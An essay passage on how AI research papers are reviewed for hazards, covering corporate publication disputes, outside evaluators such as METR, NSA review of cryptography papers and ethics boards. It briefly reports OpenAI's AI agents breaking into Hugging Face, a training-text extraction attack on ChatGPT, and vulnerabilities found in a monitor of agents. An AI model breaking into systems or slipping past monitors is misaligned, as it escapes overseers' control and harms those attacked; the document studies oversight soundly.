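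A second complaint was that OpenAI alone decided what was too dangerous, when to release the next version and who could see it early, and that outsiders who disagreed had nowhere to appeal. Researchers with early access may also fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Such a board would address the complaint about process, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thought the model should have been public from the start.

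Others suspected that OpenAI was calling its model dangerous to advertise it, or to have an excuse to keep its work to itself. The eventual full release counts against the second suspicion but not the first, since the publicity had already happened. More explanation from OpenAI would probably not have settled the matter, because sceptics would have taken it as more publicity. Someone with nothing to gain would have had to examine the evidence and confirm that the concern was real. A conference panel would face less suspicion than a company, unless its members worked for the companies whose models it was protecting.

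### Would approval survive a power to withhold?

Stanford's review was the best received of the three. It took place early, let researchers talk with the panel, and probably took little effort compared with the value of a grant. Low effort can't be the main reason, because the NeurIPS statement took most people less than two hours and some of them still mocked it. Dialogue seems more important, since the Stanford panel replied to what researchers had written, whereas most NeurIPS authors in 2020 thought nobody had taken any notice. But the Stanford group was also small, self-selected and seeking funding, so these cases can't show how much any one feature contributed.

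Early review is easier on researchers, since changing a plan hurts less than losing a year's work. The chemical researchers could foresee the misuse of their program before they built it. The student could have agreed at that stage to warn the developers and to keep the altered models off the internet. But she couldn't have told a panel about the cheaper variant of her method, because she hadn't found it yet. A later hazard review would still be needed, though early review could make it less of a shock.

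It is much less certain that researchers would still approve if a panel regularly withheld papers. NeurIPS has been able to reject papers on ethical grounds since 2020, but in 2021 it rejected one of 9,122 main-track papers on those grounds. A panel that withheld 1% would have stopped about 91. An author whose paper NeurIPS rejects loses only that conference's approval and can post the paper online the same day. A panel that withheld the paper would also ask her not to post it.

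Procedural justice theory predicts that dialogue and explanation matter most to researchers whose papers are rejected. None of the three cases tests this. NeurIPS accepted eight papers conditionally, and their authors made the changes, but they got a publication in return. Nobody seems to have published a study of how researchers felt when their papers were rejected, or whether they released the work anyway.

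## What happened when AI companies reviewed their own researchers' papers?

A conference can only refuse a paper, but an employer can forbid its researchers to publish it anywhere. A company also has more reasons to stop a paper, which might reveal a trade secret or make the company look bad as well as help criminals. In most of the disputes that have become public, researchers thought the company was protecting its business or image, and hardly anyone mentioned misuse.

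### Google and the tone of its papers

The best-known dispute was over a 2020 paper on the drawbacks of large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they learn from their training text. Its authors included Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. After Google had cleared the paper and the authors had submitted it to a conference, a manager told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's staff. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet her conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she said Google had fired her.

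Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline, and that the paper left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she first learned of the objections when a manager read them to her from a confidential document. A Google researcher in Montreal wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for gaps in the literature review. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter complaining of research censorship.

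Dean's criticism may have been fair, but it doesn't explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, because authors can usually add missing references before publication. The conference published the paper in March 2021.

Later in December 2020, journalists who had seen Google's internal web pages reported that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics" that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Eight current and former employees said this was in addition to the usual check for trade secrets. A manager had also told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. Google declined to comment. The internal pages are good evidence that the review existed, but the journalists described only a few papers that Google had asked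 researchers to change, so it isn't clear how often Google asked for changes.

One of the affected papers was similar to the student's. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had shown how to make a language model output passages of its training text, including people's contact details, and an attacker could use the same method. In an internal email obtained by reporters, one of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini, complained that Google's lawyers had made the team change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". Google said that it had no objection to the subject and had corrected legal terms the researchers had used inaccurately. None of the reported edits would have made the method harder to misuse.

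In February 2021, Dean told a Google staff meeting that the sensitive topics review was confusing, and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify its rules. Managers said that a new questionnaire would assess each project's risk and help authors through the review, and that most papers would need no extra vetting. These were sensible responses to the complaints about process. But Google also fired Margaret Mitchell that month, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had led the ethics team with Gebru and co-authored the disputed paper, so many researchers were unlikely to trust the promises. Google doesn't appear to have published any measure of whether its researchers found the new process fairer.

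OpenAI had a milder dispute about its image. In December 2025, *Wired* reported that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left in recent months. Four unnamed sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about the harm AI might do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work. Its chief strategy officer told staff that a company that puts AI into the world should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. The parting message is first-hand evidence of how one researcher felt, but the rest of the report describes a general reluctance to publish rather than a decision about a particular paper.

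### Papers that might help a competitor

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, later tightened its rules for publishing research for commercial reasons, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 after speaking to seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reposted part of the report, describes a tougher vetting process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Two people said authors often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than others.

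DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. This is consistent with the scientists' account, since a team can still publish after six months. Some scientists were clearly unhappy, and one former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish would end a scientist's career. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI start-up, also objected. She said in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the decision ended an era of openness. She had no paper under review, but her company may well have benefited from DeepMind's papers.

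Hazard reviewers could also use an embargo, and authors would at least know when the wait will end. But an author can't tell from the length of the delay whether it protects the public or the company's lead.

Sherwood News reported in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as in Google's own. The *Financial Times* had heard that one such paper revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, and that DeepMind stopped it because publication might look like a hostile act against a rival. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said that it published them after the affected company had a chance to fix the flaws. Both accounts come from unnamed people. If the first is true, DeepMind stopped the kind of paper that a hazard panel should examine, and did so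 to preserve good relations.

Some Meta researchers had a similar complaint six months later. In October 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) now had to put its work through an additional review before publishing it. Two unnamed people described the new rule, and six said that some FAIR members saw it as a restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

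Meta denied that it had stopped anyone from publishing and called research one of the pillars of its AI division, according to heise online's *FAIR*. Nobody reported that the review had blocked a particular paper. Both sides may be right, because a review can approve every paper and still irritate people who used to publish without one.

Two of the sources said that the review bothered Yann LeCun, a co-founder of FAIR, so much that he talked about stepping down as its chief scientist. He left Meta soon afterwards to start a company, but the review was probably only part of the reason. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* also mentions that Meta had appointed another chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, for its new superintelligence group, and LeCun had long thought that the industry was wrong to rely on language models.

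Most of the evidence on DeepMind and Meta comes from anonymous sources. Companies usually forbid staff to talk to reporters about internal matters, so anonymity doesn't mean the accounts are false, but outsiders can't tell how many colleagues agreed with them. The accounts also suggest that some researchers thought complaining to a newspaper was safer or more useful than complaining to their managers.

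### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies also review reports by outside evaluators they have allowed to examine their systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later. But in October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

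The report relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks. They said both companies were still asking for strict control on 5 October, though one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Both companies disputed part of this description. Anthropic said it didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to approve reports by firms that were new to it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It normally removed confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

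More than 200 researchers had already signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for access, whether or not anyone says so.

Evaluators' own accounts give some evidence for her point, and show that a company can influence what they write without using a veto. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether humans could lose control of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited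 and redacted the report. In an earlier assessment of several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR explained that it depends on good relationships with them and had therefore contested relatively few redactions.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, and had not said what he did wrong or when.

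OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and, beyond that, a significant breach of trust. It also denied, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that raising safety concerns had anything to do with the firings. OpenAI has not published the investigation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the firings may affect colleagues badly. Researchers whose job includes discussing dangers with outsiders need to know what they may tell them, and they can't learn that from a dismissal without detailed reasons.

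### What has happened since

The rules for evaluators became more favourable within days. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remained off limits. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic was developing three levels of access:

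| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval but with redactions that they can publicly challenge |
| Third, which METR has | About as much as an employee | Similar to the second level |

At the upper levels, Anthropic can redact a fact but can't stop an evaluator from telling readers that the redaction seems unjustified. Evaluators at the first level don't have that protection. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was at the first level when it reviewed the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's risk report. Approval before publication is perhaps easiest to defend on this subject, but this is also where an outsider would most want to know whether the company had cut something because it was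 embarrassing.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later that month, two people, one from METR and one from Redwood, reported on three weeks they had spent testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR (2026), so OpenAI was evidently willing to let outsiders publish some unflattering results.

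A harder case came in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely, disclose that there were redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

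Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details were commercially sensitive, and they might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that the project began well before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it, so it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its October promises.

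McCandlish was unusually frank in giving both reasons, but they are almost impossible to separate in this case because the same facts that would help a rival catch up would also speed up AI development elsewhere. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month. This gave it another reason to guard its secrets. Whether readers see a sensible precaution or a respectable excuse will depend on whether they trust Anthropic, and the published text can't show which view is right.

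### Can authors tell what stopped their paper?

Suppose the student now works for the company whose safeguards she broke. Her paper would help criminals, show rivals how the company trains its models, and lead newspapers to report that a teenager could undo the safeguards in an afternoon. If one committee considers all this and replies only that the paper is "too sensitive", she won't know which objection mattered, so she can't answer it. Removing her settings from the paper could address a worry about misuse, but it wouldn't help if the worry is bad publicity.

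She may also stop believing the company when it does cite danger. Suppose it stops 100 papers, 10 because of misuse and 90 to protect its business or image. It cites safety for all 10 and, because this sounds better, for 20 of the 90. Its safety claims would then be true only one time in three (10 of 30). If someone independent could keep the false claims down to 2, they would be true five times in six (10 of 12), even though the company would stop just as many papers.

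The real cases support only part of this argument:

| Case | Reason for the restriction, and who gave it | Did the company cite danger to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru's paper | Faults in the paper, according to Google; protecting its image, according to critics | No |
| Google's paper on extracting training text | Inaccurate legal terms, according to Google; a softer tone, according to Carlini | No |
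| DeepMind's new rules | Competition and image, according to unnamed scientists | No |
| Meta's extra review | Products and competition, according to The Information | No |
| OpenAI's economists | Protecting its image, according to unnamed sources | No |
| METR's report on Anthropic | Commercial sensitivity and faster AI development elsewhere, according to Anthropic | Yes |

Authors had trouble finding out why a company objected. Gebru had to ask who was behind the criticism, and Carlini and Google disagreed about the purpose of the same edits. Researchers also resented reviews that seemed to serve the company, some enough to protest publicly, talk to the press or leave. But in five of the six cases the company never claimed to be preventing harm to outsiders, so the cases aren't evidence that researchers reject a warning about danger because it comes from the office that also guards trade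 secrets, though it seems quite likely that they do.

The sixth case shows the mixture of reasons clearly, but METR was an outside evaluator and had agreed to the redactions in advance. It published its conclusions and described what had been redacted. An employee who had spent a year on a paper might have reacted very differently.

To test the idea properly, a company would need to describe the same decision to researchers in two ways. In both versions, a committee would stop a paper for the same stated reason, but in the first it would consider only misuse, while in the second it would also protect the company's image. If researchers were much less willing to accept the second version, combining the two purposes would itself be reducing acceptance. No company appears to have tried this. Some of the resentment may also have depended on the reviewers' profession, since lawyers and public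 relations staff took part in the reviews at Google.

A company that combines these reviews also risks mission creep, as happened when ethics boards expanded from medical experiments to interviews. A committee that can block papers for being dangerous will find it convenient to call embarrassing papers dangerous.

### Reviews that went smoothly

These disputes, like the horror stories about ethics boards, can't show what usually happens. Google, DeepMind and Meta have published thousands of papers between them, and most of the researchers presumably had no serious trouble with review.

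At least one hazard-related delay at a company seems to have caused no resentment. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind and several universities found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, it sometimes began to print its training text instead, including personal details. They told OpenAI at the end of August, waited the 90 days that are customary for software flaws, and published in late November. The researchers shared the purpose of the delay, which had a fixed end and followed a custom of their own profession, and OpenAI could use the time. They might well have waited without a company committee, so a committee should not get the credit.

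Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. But this was an easy case among the outside evaluations. The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's own internal report, so it gave the company less to worry about than the November assessment did.

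Earlier in the year, METR had tried a partial answer to the problem of mixed reasons. Anthropic let METR read the full version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, including the passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public. METR (2026) then judged the redactions against four criteria, including how much they covered and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them. Readers still couldn't see the redacted passages, but someone outside the company had checked the reasons for withholding them. An employee whose company blocks a paper could benefit from the same kind of check, if the outside reviewer didn't depend on the company for future access.

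Published rules for hazard review are rare. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, but it didn't explain how it would decide what to withhold. The many safety policies METR has collected from companies such as Amazon, Google DeepMind and Microsoft mainly concern testing and releasing models. The clearest exception is Conjecture, a small London company that published its internal policy on hazardous information in 2022. The policy classed projects as secret, private or public and set rules for who could learn about each kind, so researchers could know before starting a project whether they would be free to talk about it. Conjecture was young, and its staff had chosen to join a company openly worried about dangerous AI, so their acceptance of such a rule would be weak evidence of how researchers at Google or Meta would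 respond.

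## Does it matter whether reviewers are technical peers, lawyers or communications staff?

Suppose the student gets a letter telling her to take the exact settings out of her paper. She will probably assume that the signer understood the method if he is a scientist who has broken safeguards himself, but if the company's head of communications signed it, she may suspect that the real reason is concern about press coverage. Lawyers and public relations staff took part in the reviews that angered researchers at Google, so some of the anger may have been about who was reviewing their work.

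### Competence, impartiality and goodwill

Trust in a reviewer has at least three parts. Competence is the ability to judge the paper and its dangers. Impartiality means having nothing to gain from the decision. Goodwill means wanting the work published if that can be done safely. A rival may understand the paper's method and still want it delayed. A lawyer may have nothing to gain but refuse because refusing is less trouble.

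The table gives rough expectations, which many individuals won't fit.

| Reviewer | Competence | Impartiality | Goodwill towards the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical peer | Can tell whether the method works and is new, but may know little about criminals | May be a friend or a rival | Usually high, since peers publish too |
| Lawyer | Knows the law on privacy, contracts and exports, but not the method | Has no part in scientific rivalries, but acts for the institution | Depends on what the institution wants |
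| Communications staff | Can predict how the press will describe the paper | Has the job of protecting the institution's image | Higher for good news than for bad |
| Security specialist | Knows what attackers can already do and what would help them | May work for an agency or company with its own interests | May prefer secrecy out of habit |
| Outsider | Can speak for people at risk, but needs someone to explain the method | Usually has no stake in the field | Owes more to the public than to the author |

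Peers may have another advantage if people value a hearing partly because it shows that their group respects them. Courtesy from a fellow scientist should then mean more to the student than courtesy from a lawyer, though rudeness should also hurt more.

### When codebreakers reviewed mathematicians

American researchers in cryptography, the study of codes, once had to deal with reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) who were highly competent but plainly not impartial. The agency deciphers foreign communications and protects the US government's own. It was almost alone in doing advanced cryptography until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish powerful new methods.

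Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, described the quarrel that followed. In 1977 an NSA employee, giving only his home address, warned an engineering society that presenting some of the new papers might break arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. The next year the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented, or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't justify the order, say how long it would last or tell him how to appeal. The government withdrew the order about two months later, after protests.

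According to ACM (1994), a report on encryption policy for the Association for Computing Machinery, the NSA's director warned that open publication was harming national security and that the agency would seek a law to limit publication unless somebody found another solution.

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau counted eight academic members, most of them mathematicians and computer scientists, and one member from the NSA, a lawyer named Daniel Schwartz. Professional societies had nominated the scientists.

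The group considered making researchers submit all cryptography papers to the NSA. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearance and couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected more cooperation with a voluntary scheme. In January 1981 they approved a two-year trial on these terms:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they sent them to a journal.
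- It would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a panel of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the President's science adviser three, but the NSA would not have to follow the panel's advice.
- Neither authors nor journals had to take part, or do what the NSA asked.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real codes. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report to justify controls. He also pointed to a Justice Department memorandum that had found the arms export rules unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their ideas. He thought the NSA should protect its work by staying ahead of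 everyone else.

Wallerstein reported that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and found a security problem in two, both resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gave a total of 35, with "minor changes" suggested in two. By Wallerstein's estimate, the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 would be at least about half a year's output, and many authors evidently took part. But the Association for Computing Machinery, which encouraged authors to submit, didn't ask whether they had, so it isn't known how many didn't.

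The scheme continued beyond its two years. It was still running in 1994, according to ACM, and in 1996, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). By then some authors had withheld papers at the NSA's request, but such requests were few. Both reports found no long-term chilling effect on research, but their findings are not independent, because the Council cited the ACM report, whose lead author was Landau. The quarrel over papers had faded by the early 1990s, when researchers and the NSA were mostly arguing about who should set the standards for civilian encryption and whether the police should be able to unlock encrypted telephone calls.

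Davida's fear of compulsion was reasonable in 1981, when the NSA was openly considering a law, but the review was still voluntary fifteen years later. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and that this would become more likely as the field grew. It also disliked reviewing a paper at the same time as the journal, presumably because the journal's referees would already have read it.

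### Why the researchers put up with it

Competence probably helped scientists accept reviewers from the NSA, a spy agency, but it may not have been enough on its own. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was already routinely sending its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSA also sometimes showed goodwill. It apparently helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of the leading academic cryptographers, and he thanked the agency publicly.

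But the NSA also asked for very little, and authors could refuse. MIT objected when the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, wanted a grant condition requiring researchers to hold back potentially secret results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them, and the two sides had to negotiate different wording. MIT was happy to have the NSA read its papers but not to accept a duty to wait, which suggests that a reviewer's power may matter as much as their profession. A panel that regularly delayed AI papers couldn't expect researchers to accept it as readily as they accepted the NSA.

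Cryptography was also an unusually easy field to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one agency that understood the subject from using it every day. A large AI conference receives thousands of papers, and no organisation knows every way criminals might use them.

### What peers can miss

The cryptographers in the study group could check a proof but didn't know enough to judge the damage it might do. Some of the NSA's encoding equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes and machines to last until 2030. A theoretical paper on newer equipment might therefore have shortened the life of the older machines, and a mathematician refereeing it had no way of knowing this. Likewise, an AI researcher may see that the student's method works on three models without knowing that criminals have been stuck on exactly the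 step it makes easy.

Peers may also share the author's enthusiasm. People who have spent years breaking safeguards will enjoy a clever new way to do it, and they may think publication is so obviously good that they hardly look for reasons against it.

In a small specialism, it is hard to find technical peers who are neither friends nor rivals of the researcher. Suppose forty people can properly judge the student's method. Eight work with her or her supervisor, ten others have recently written papers with one of the two, and seven are racing to publish something similar. That leaves fifteen, some of whom may need her supervisor's good opinion next year.

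Security specialists have the opposite blind spot. The NSA worried that foreign governments would learn to write better codes, but American businesses needed better codes too. Landau noted that Soviet buyers got record amounts of American grain in 1972 and 1973, helped by information from tapped calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. Advisers to the National Science Foundation called the NSA's review unnecessary and likely to damage research on civilian uses. On a hazard panel, a specialist who works mainly on attacks may similarly give too little weight to the defenders who would learn from the student's paper.

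Outside reviewers sometimes notice problems that insiders have missed. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Ethics From the Inside*, the former chair of a consulting company's ethics board described surveys in Africa that tested blood for HIV. The company had planned to keep the samples anonymous and give nobody their results. Ethics boards at some of the countries' health ministries objected, so the company arranged for participants to get their results at clinics. Later, some ministries wanted people with syphilis to be treated on the spot. The researchers and their own board resisted at first, because the company had never provided treatment, but they came to believe that the change had made the research more ethical. Because the ministries had the power to insist, the company's compliance is weak evidence that it accepted their review as legitimate. The change of mind is better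 evidence, though we have only the chair's account of it.

### From professors to compliance staff

American ethics boards began as a form of peer review, but professors no longer make most of the decisions. The sociologist Sarah Babb explains in *Regulating Human Research* (2020) that until about the late 1990s, an unpaid professor typically ran the board with one clerical assistant. After a series of research scandals, the government punished several prominent institutions. The rules were complicated, and the federal office in charge couldn't set formal precedents to clarify them. When Babb visited, it had 22 employees and oversaw more than ten thousand boards. It mostly checked whether a board had followed the procedures and kept records to prove it.

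Professors are bad at this kind of work when they have other jobs to do, so institutions hired full-time staff for it. By 2007 more than half of the ethics offices in one survey had at least three full-time staff. At most research institutions, staff now decide whether a study is exempt and tell researchers what to change before the board sees it. Some also sit on the board and approve low-risk studies themselves.

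At first the new offices read the rules as strictly as they could, which seriously obstructed medical research. From the mid-2000s they used standard procedures and software to make review faster and cheaper. Babb argues that full-time staff are better than volunteers at applying detailed rules, recording each decision and controlling costs. Most of the fifty or more people she interviewed were current or former administrators, who were likely to think well of their profession. She also didn't test whether researchers accept a decision more willingly from staff or from a professor.

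Her account still fits what researchers say they want. In the American survey of what scientists look for in a board, speed ranked first, and knowledge of the procedures and national policy was also in the top five. Paid staff may well be better than professors at both, so researchers who say that only their peers should judge them might be happier with a good office that answers in a week.

The change also had drawbacks. A 2007 survey found that the median cost of running a board at an academic medical centre was $781,224 a year, with staff salaries the largest item. Scientists clashed with staff over study design, and some offices began following procedure for its own sake. Babb also wasn't sure a graduate student today could do what she did in the 1990s, when she went to a semi-authoritarian country and quoted professionals by name on government policy.

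Zachary Schrag, a historian and critic of ethics boards, reviewed Babb's book in the AAUP's *Outsourcing Ethics*. He noted that staff check applications against checklists instead of judging them as peers or ethicists. He also highlighted administrators' admission to Babb that they felt obliged to help their institutions avoid bad headlines. This suggests that an ethics office can do some communications work even if it employs no communications staff.

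Administrators don't always make review stricter, though. Some later campaigned for a more flexible reading of the rules, which gave sociologists and anthropologists some relief. The earlier strictness seems to have come mainly from fear of federal penalties, and professors with the same fear might have been just as strict.

### The case for lawyers

A hazard panel will face questions that scientists shouldn't answer alone. The student's examples may contain someone's private details, her contract with a developer may forbid her to publish, and sending the altered models abroad may break an export law. A lawyer can answer these questions, or at least say which answers are uncertain.

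Lawyers can also protect authors. After the warning letter of 1977, MIT's lawyers advised its scientists to stop sending out their paper while they looked into the matter. The scientists then presented it as planned and resumed distributing it. Stanford researchers consulted the university's counsel before giving their talk. At the same symposium, faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. The lawyers caused a short delay but helped researchers face a threat that few mathematicians could have assessed.

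Another argument for lawyers is that they handle secrets under professional rules, so the student might feel safer telling one about her cheaper variant. But a company's lawyer acts for the company, so she can't safely assume he will keep her secrets from her managers.

Lawyers are also used to asking which written rule covers a case and how similar cases were decided. This could give authors fewer conflicting decisions from different panels. It could equally make a panel consistently too strict, as the ethics offices were when they all adopted the most cautious reading of the same rules.

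### Is it the profession that matters?

None of these cases isolates the effect of the reviewer's profession. The cryptographers' reviewers asked for little and couldn't compel anyone. Compliance staff replaced professors just as the government was getting tougher, so researchers who resented the new offices may have been reacting to the extra demands.

Surveys of scientists provide slightly more direct evidence. Many researchers in the survey summarised by the National Academies doubted that their board was qualified to make all its judgements, which suggests that competence matters to them. But those boards included many professors, who can know as little as a lawyer about a field far from their own. Isolating the effect of profession would require showing researchers the same decision, with the same reasons, from a scientist, a lawyer and a press officer. It is a reasonable guess that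 they would accept it most readily from the scientist, but neither the histories nor the surveys establish this.

### Who should have a vote?

A panel could include all these professions and give each member a vote. The consulting company's ethics board took a step towards this. It began with six employees and an outside ethicist. Other departments asked for seats once they saw that the board could delay projects and the income from them. Management agreed, partly to win wider acceptance, and the chair says the board gained respect as a result. Nominees had to be technically capable and of high integrity, and nobody could help decide on a project they were working on. This is one chair's recollection, but it makes sense that people object less to a board when a colleague they trust is on it.

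If everyone on a review panel has a vote, members may be voting on different questions. Suppose a company's panel has two AI researchers, a security specialist, a lawyer and a communications officer. One researcher votes against publishing a student's paper because he thinks it would help criminals. The lawyer votes against it for fear of a lawsuit, and the communications officer for fear of bad press. The other researcher and the security specialist would publish it. The panel stops the paper by three votes to two, although only one member thinks it is dangerous.

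If the vote had been limited to the two researchers and the security specialist, with the others advising them, they would have voted two to one to publish. The lawyer could still tell them that a law forbids publication, but he would have to name the law.

But advisers can end up making the decisions. When Babb served on Boston College's board, she and her colleagues regularly relied on staff to know the regulations, and over the years staff at most research institutions took over the decisions that required such knowledge. Something similar may have happened in cryptography. In 1987 Congress put a civilian agency in charge of civilian computer security standards and made the NSA its adviser. Critics soon complained that the NSA was still in charge, since it had designed the digital signature standard that the civilian agency proposed in 1991. People at the NSA disputed this. A hazard panel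 could reduce the risk of advisers taking over by getting legal advice in writing and recording where it disagreed.

Schrag described an arrangement at his own university, George Mason, that keeps the staff's role but puts it under faculty oversight. A faculty board helped choose the manager of the ethics office, and it reviews the office's procedures. This might be more practical for a conference with thousands of submissions than asking professors to decide every case, though Schrag didn't say whether researchers at George Mason are happier with the decisions.

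For a company, I would separate the decision on hazard from the decision on business interest.

 

Researchers, a security specialist and an outsider could decide whether the paper would help someone do harm. The business side could decide, under its own name, whether the paper gave away a trade secret. Communications staff could help explain the result and warn if a press release repeated a dangerous detail, but they wouldn't vote on either question. The student would then know which objection to answer. The company could still stop her paper for commercial reasons, and she would probably resent that, but she would have less reason to doubt the next warning about danger.

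The separation would be imperfect, because some facts are both commercially valuable and dangerous, as Anthropic said of the details it removed from METR's report. The business side could also pressure the hazard panel. The chair of the consulting company's board recalled pressure to let profitable work go ahead, especially when the economy was weak. In one case, a law firm defending a manufacturer wanted a study of the health effects of industrial waste in a community's water, and had specified a design that would greatly understate the effects. The board worked to strengthen the design, and the client cancelled the contract. A company with a separate hazard panel also has to be willing to lose money in this way.

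## Why have scientists honoured research moratoria that nobody could enforce?

The NSA asked little of the cryptographers who sent it their papers, and they could ignore its requests. Other scientists have given up much more with just as little compulsion. The moratoria discussed here are temporary halts to a line of research, called by scientists themselves. Those who honour them stop experiments or hold back results that might have made them famous. If AI researchers would do this for a hazard panel, the panel would need almost no powers. But some moratoria failed, and for most of the others, the evidence that they held comes largely from the people who called them.

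### Joliot's refusal

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with no job, saw that if each split released more neutrons, these might split further atoms in a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's 1976 *Physics Today* article, *Scientists with a secret*.

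Fermi thought a bomb unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. In March he argued at length with Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, about whether to publish. He then said he would abide by the majority's wish, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia group's papers. People with a moral conviction often reject a decision even when the procedure was fair, but Fermi seems to have accepted this one because he had made his case and been in the minority. This account comes from Szilard, who won the argument and may not have been impartial.

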